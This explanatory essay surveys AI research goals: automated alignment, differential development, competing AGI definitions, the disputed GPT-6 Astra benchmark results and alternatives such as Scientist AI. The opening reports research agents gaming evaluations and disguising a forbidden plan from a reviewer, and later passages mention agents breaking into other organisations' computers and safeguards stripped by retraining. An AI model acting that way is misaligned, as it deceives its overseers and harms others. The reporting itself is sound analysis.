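Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but none of the paper's reported methods came from those attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. These are only the cases that the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

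The experiment covered problems for which people already had tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about research that nobody can easily check. Even if the agents did not deliberately sabotage it, their work could contain serious errors that both people and other agents missed. A company might then release a dangerous model, believing it was safe.

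More capable agents won't necessarily help safety research more than capability research, because a company can use the same agents for both. Chen and colleagues expect that safety may improve more slowly because feedback on it is harder to get than feedback on capability. Some safety failures appear only when a model works for days, and researchers need many long runs to study them.

### Should protective technologies come first?

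The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people. The programmer Vitalik Buterin advocates a version called d/acc, which emphasises decentralised defences. Both proposals concern the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a tool for designing viruses will arrive in ten years and a reliable defence in twelve. Delaying both by five years still leaves people unprotected for two years, but bringing the defence forward by two years closes the gap.

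Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, doubts that alignment research offers much protection, though it might seem an obvious choice for faster funding. He thinks the greater danger is that very capable AI will make destructive technologies easier to discover. People can also remove a model's safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model to give far more help with making pandemic viruses cost only a few hundred dollars. Laboratories that screen orders for genetic material would still provide some protection if a model's safeguards failed.

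The main objection to the proposal is that researchers can't tell in advance which work will protect people. Quantum mechanics helped to produce both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and Nielsen argues that people couldn't have had one without the other. The results on safetywashing also support the objection. People could argue equally well that several kinds of robustness test measured something different from capability, but Ren and colleagues found that this was true of jailbreak tests and not of some older tests. Researchers also still disagree about the overall effect of RLHF, years after developing it.

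This objection is much stronger for basic research than for work close to a particular use. Biologists had begun work toward making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Many of them then concluded that such bacteria might evade immune systems and spread unchecked, and publicly abandoned the work before anyone had made one. Researchers can also measure what a technique does and change course, as Ren and colleagues recommend for safety benchmarks.

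A funder can do good with imperfect predictions, but how much depends on the harm a wrong choice does as well as how often she makes one. Suppose she identifies protective projects correctly 60 percent of the time. If a correct choice does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does 1 unit of harm, she does 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units of good on average. If a wrong choice does 2 units of harm, the average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and she would do better to fund nothing. Projects with few harmful uses, such as screening orders for genetic material, are therefore a safer choice than research into what makes viruses spread, even if that research might lead to a vaccine.

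## Should AGI be the field's goal?

People can more easily decide which research to speed up if they agree on where the field is going, and many researchers would say it is going towards AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) calls human-level intelligence a "north-star goal" for many in the field. But people who share this goal may still want different research, because they define AGI differently.

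### What would researchers be aiming at?

The most mathematical definition comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed how psychologists had defined intelligence and concluded that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

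- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives information and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a job, which gives the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
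- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 3 bits to describe and one that takes 10. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned half the possible reward in each would score about 0.063. A specialist that earned all the possible reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one would score about 0.001. Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue would likewise score very low because it can only play chess.

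Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make the score usable because they thought researchers needed a more precise definition of intelligence to measure progress reliably. The weights, which make a trivial guessing game count for far more than running a hospital, are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

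The formula doesn't measure whether the rewards are good for people. An environment that rewards an agent for curing patients counts the same as an equally complex one that rewards it for poisoning them. Legg and Hutter deliberately left open what causes the rewards, so that the definition would cover any goal. A researcher who wanted to raise Υ would work on learning quickly from any kind of feedback, and could ignore what to reward.

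OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A group with this aim would build agents that do whole jobs with little supervision. Morris and colleagues like that the definition focuses on what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally, but they object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They also point out that the law may bar a system from valuable work it is able to do, so they would define AGI by what a system could do and not by whether anyone uses it.

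Their own proposal compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. It rates narrow and general systems separately, with five levels of performance above "No AI". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the upper levels.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU |
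| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

To count as general at a given level, a system has to perform at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1. They think most definitions of AGI correspond to Level 2, which means being as good as a typical skilled adult, and OpenAI's to Level 4, which means beating 99 skilled adults out of 100. Two people can therefore agree that the field should build AGI but want systems of very different ability.

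The levels don't settle which tasks count, and Morris and colleagues say that a standard set of tests still has to be built. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing, and that they propose five levels of generality as well. Google researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. Such a list gives researchers another programme, which is to look for things that people can do and machines can't.

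### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the goal makes it harder to choose good ones. They describe six traps:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same term and assume they want the same thing. News reports and marketing repeat claims about AGI without saying what they mean by it.
- Supercharging bad science: vague terms make weak claims hard to refute. One group presented a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination".
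- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice about values as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of the paper's examples.
- Goal lottery: luck or incentives decide which goals people adopt. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations at once had become widely available.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but a system that is supposed to work in any environment has none.
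- Normalized exclusion: the people AI will affect have no say in its goals. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement in 2023 under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically. They also recommend pursuing many goals, sharing computing power more evenly among them, and letting more people, including users, data annotators and experts from other fields, help choose them.

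They say that AGI makes these problems worse, not that it created them. Comparing AGI with the goal of curing cancer helps show how much worse. In cancer research too, luck and money affect which treatments scientists study, vague hypotheses produce bad papers, and patients often have little say. These three traps (goal lottery, bad science and exclusion) therefore threaten any ambitious goal, although the cost of training large models makes exclusion worse in AI. Cancer researchers also make value judgments, such as weighing a longer life against a more comfortable one, but they usually know they are doing so.

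Generality debt is much more specific to AGI. Researchers develop a cancer drug to treat a known disease, rather than leaving doctors to find out later what it treats. The illusion of consensus is also unusually strong for AGI because the term, unlike "cancer", has no agreed meaning. Its definitions range from matching a typical adult's performance to generating $100 billion in profits.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether better definitions would solve these problems. They accept that Morris and colleagues separate disagreements that earlier definitions had hidden, and that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps. But they think people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, and a unifying goal conflicts with pursuing many specific ones. They also think the term now attracts so much hype that careful definitions won't help. If the field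 must have one overall goal, they say, it should be to support and benefit people.

That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and it fails their own test of specificity. They defend it by arguing that researchers know how to find out whether a product meets people's needs. Researchers can do this for a particular product, as the Swedish breast-screening trial showed, but this doesn't give them a way to choose between better screening and better schools.

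Their argument against a single goal is stronger than their argument against AGI. A field can have many goals while some of its researchers try to build AGI, just as some physicists look for a theory of everything. The AAAI members who preferred an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly could accept this arrangement too.

### The case for aiming at AGI

A shared target lets researchers compare their systems and lets governments plan ahead. It may also produce better methods. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that when he asked his professors at Harvard about AI research, they showed him language programs that relied heavily on hand-written rules. He thought such programs would never lead to AGI and preferred an idea from Turing's 1950 paper, a "child machine" that learns from a teacher's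 rewards and punishments. Brockman argues that programmers can write rules only for problems they understand, but a machine that learns might solve problems that nobody understands.

The history of the field mostly supports him. Statistical learning became the dominant approach to speech recognition, and chatbots now handle many language tasks that used to need separate programs. A researcher who wanted only a better dictation program might never have developed the general method.

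But this is an argument for general methods, and a general method can produce a narrow system. AlphaFold learns from data in much the same way as a language model, but it only predicts protein structures. Defenders of AGI must also argue that one system trained on everything will do better than many systems trained separately. That is often true of language tasks, where skills carry over from one to another, but it is less clear for reading X-rays.

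The possible benefits are also very large, so delaying them could do great harm. About 60 million people die every year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. This is the best argument for urgency, but the same arithmetic also shows when delay is worthwhile. There are about 8 billion people, so a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of AGI killing everyone by 6 million / 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. The median researcher in the survey by AI Impacts put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10 percent. If that estimate is anywhere near right, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only a hundredth, such as from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

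Delaying AGI by a year would gain nothing if nobody worked on safety in that time, and a forecast of extinction is much less reliable than a count of deaths. But the harm from delay may also be exaggerated, because new treatments would still need trials and specialised tools might prevent some of the deaths without AGI.

### Is Astra an AGI?

A shared target is useful only if people can tell when someone has reached it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Jensen Huang of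 Nvidia said AGI had arrived but did not define it. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such claims confuse the debate and that Astra falls short of the usual definitions.

The best evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and aim players have to work out for themselves. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two top scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

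The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensing long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

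In July, OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness understated what its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. According to The Decoder, Sol scored 7.8 percent because the harness threw away its reasoning after every action. OpenAI has a point, because a person playing these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize's position is also reasonable, since it wants to compare models under the same conditions and believes that a future AGI should manage with its own notes.

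Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, including one by The Next Web, which later explained the error in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, which is still a large improvement. The article adds that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. A score therefore measures a model and its software together, so a goal such as "99 percent on ARC-AGI-3" means little unless it specifies the software.

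(Reports differ on whether OpenAI's features are open to others. The Next Web says any developer can use them, while Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers can't. Probably any customer can use them with OpenAI's models, but a rival can't run its own model through them.)

Efficiency also depends on what one counts. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, which is impressive because ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines. But the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses. At that rate, the same money would have paid for more than 1,400 human attempts, far more than there are games in the test.

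By OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the evidence is weaker still. Live Science reports that Astra ranked below Sol when the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared them on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The Next Web puts the drop at roughly 80 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. On that scale a drop of *d* points means an expected success rate against the old rating of

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

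For 80 points this is about 39 percent, so judges would usually have preferred Sol's work. These tasks are based on GDPval, a test OpenAI designed, and Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials. One benchmark can't show that Astra is worse at economically valuable work in general, and OpenAI reports gains on other office tasks. Still, Astra may have gone backwards by one definition of AGI even though it made a great advance by another.

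Other judges disagreed as well. The research firm Forrester called Astra an early form of competent AGI, though it conceded that the model's learning lasts only for a session. The AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. ARC Prize says that Astra is not proof of AGI, because the games in its test are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. It had said before anyone passed the test that passing wouldn't be proof, so it did not change its standard afterwards.

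ARC Prize still can't give funders a fixed target, because it replaces each test once machines have mastered it. Its co-founder François Chollet says that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't establish in advance which result would count as success. DARPA's answer after HARPY was to agree on the test beforehand. To do the same for AGI, people would have to agree on the tasks, the human comparison group, the software, the budget and the amount of supervision. They would then have the kind of specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, and wouldn't need the term "AGI". Brockman, quoted by Siegler, now describes AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Such a concept can motivate people, but they can't use it to measure their progress.

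### What else could the field aim for?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger lies in building agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data and estimate how probable each one is. Another would answer questions by averaging over those theories.

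Suppose someone asks whether an experiment will release a dangerous substance. A theory with a probability of 0.8 puts the risk at 1 percent, and another with a probability of 0.2 puts it at 50 percent. The system would weight both estimates by these probabilities and answer 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 11 percent, rather than the 1 percent it would give if it used only the more probable theory. Bengio and colleagues also want to use such a system as a guardrail that would block another AI's action if the predicted risk of harm was too high.

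This would avoid some of the reasons a machine might deceive people or resist being switched off. But a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. The system also can't consider every possible theory, so its estimates could be badly wrong in the unfamiliar cases where a guardrail matters most. Customers are already paying for agents, and Bengio and colleagues propose the guardrail partly because they expect some people to build agents anyway.

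A less radical alternative is to build specific tools for specific problems, such as the program in the breast-screening trial. Users can test such a tool against the outcome they care about. If the tool needs a skilled user, that person is also less likely to suffer the loss of bargaining power that Brynjolfsson fears. But each tool needs its own data, experts and money, so rare problems may never get one, whereas a general model can at least attempt them. Narrow tools can also be unsafe, as the drug-design program that produced toxic molecules showed.

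Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University doubt that AGI is the right thing to seek or fear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world through people and institutions. Like Wagstaff, Narayanan stresses in his slides on the essay that a good test result doesn't make a useful product. He and Kapoor add that inventing methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them take different amounts of time. In their outline of the essay, they call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and say policymakers should focus on reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient.

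The many new apps that hardly anyone downloads fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well. The break-ins of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computers, fit it less well because they didn't depend on society adopting the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better-defended computers would have kept the agents out. Their argument is weakest where developers use their own AI. A company that automates its AI research doesn't have to persuade hospitals or banks to change how they work, so the slow spread of products may not slow it down.

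Others think superintelligence is a coherent enough concept to justify a ban on developing it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for such a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably. Signatories included Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The ban would cover systems that far outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so it would allow AGI at the level of a typical skilled adult.

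These proposals would change researchers' work in different ways:

| Proposal | Stop | Continue | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Making general-purpose agents more capable | Research on prediction and uncertainty | Building non-agentic systems and using them to check agents |
| Specific tools | Treating AGI as the aim of the whole field | General learning methods, and tools that already help | Choosing problems with the people affected, and measuring outcomes for them |
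| Normal technology | Planning around a sudden arrival of superintelligence | Improving models and products | Studying how people actually use AI, and strengthening defences outside the models |
| Superintelligence statement | Trying to build superintelligence until both conditions are met | Work on less capable AI, such as medical tools | Gathering the evidence that scientists and the public would need |

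A researcher could combine some of these approaches by building specific tools, studying how people use them and supporting the prohibition. But Narayanan and Kapoor can't easily accept a prohibition on something they consider incoherent, and under Bengio's plan, people would give up the agents that many companies now sell.

The prohibition also needs a threshold that regulators can identify. Someone would have to decide before a training run whether the model might outperform everyone at almost everything, which would be difficult because experts couldn't agree whether Astra matched ordinary people even after its release. Regulators could use a cruder limit, such as the amount of computing power in a training run. That would be easy to check, but it would miss better methods that need less computing. Developers who feared that a rival would secretly exceed the limit would also still have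 a reason to hurry.
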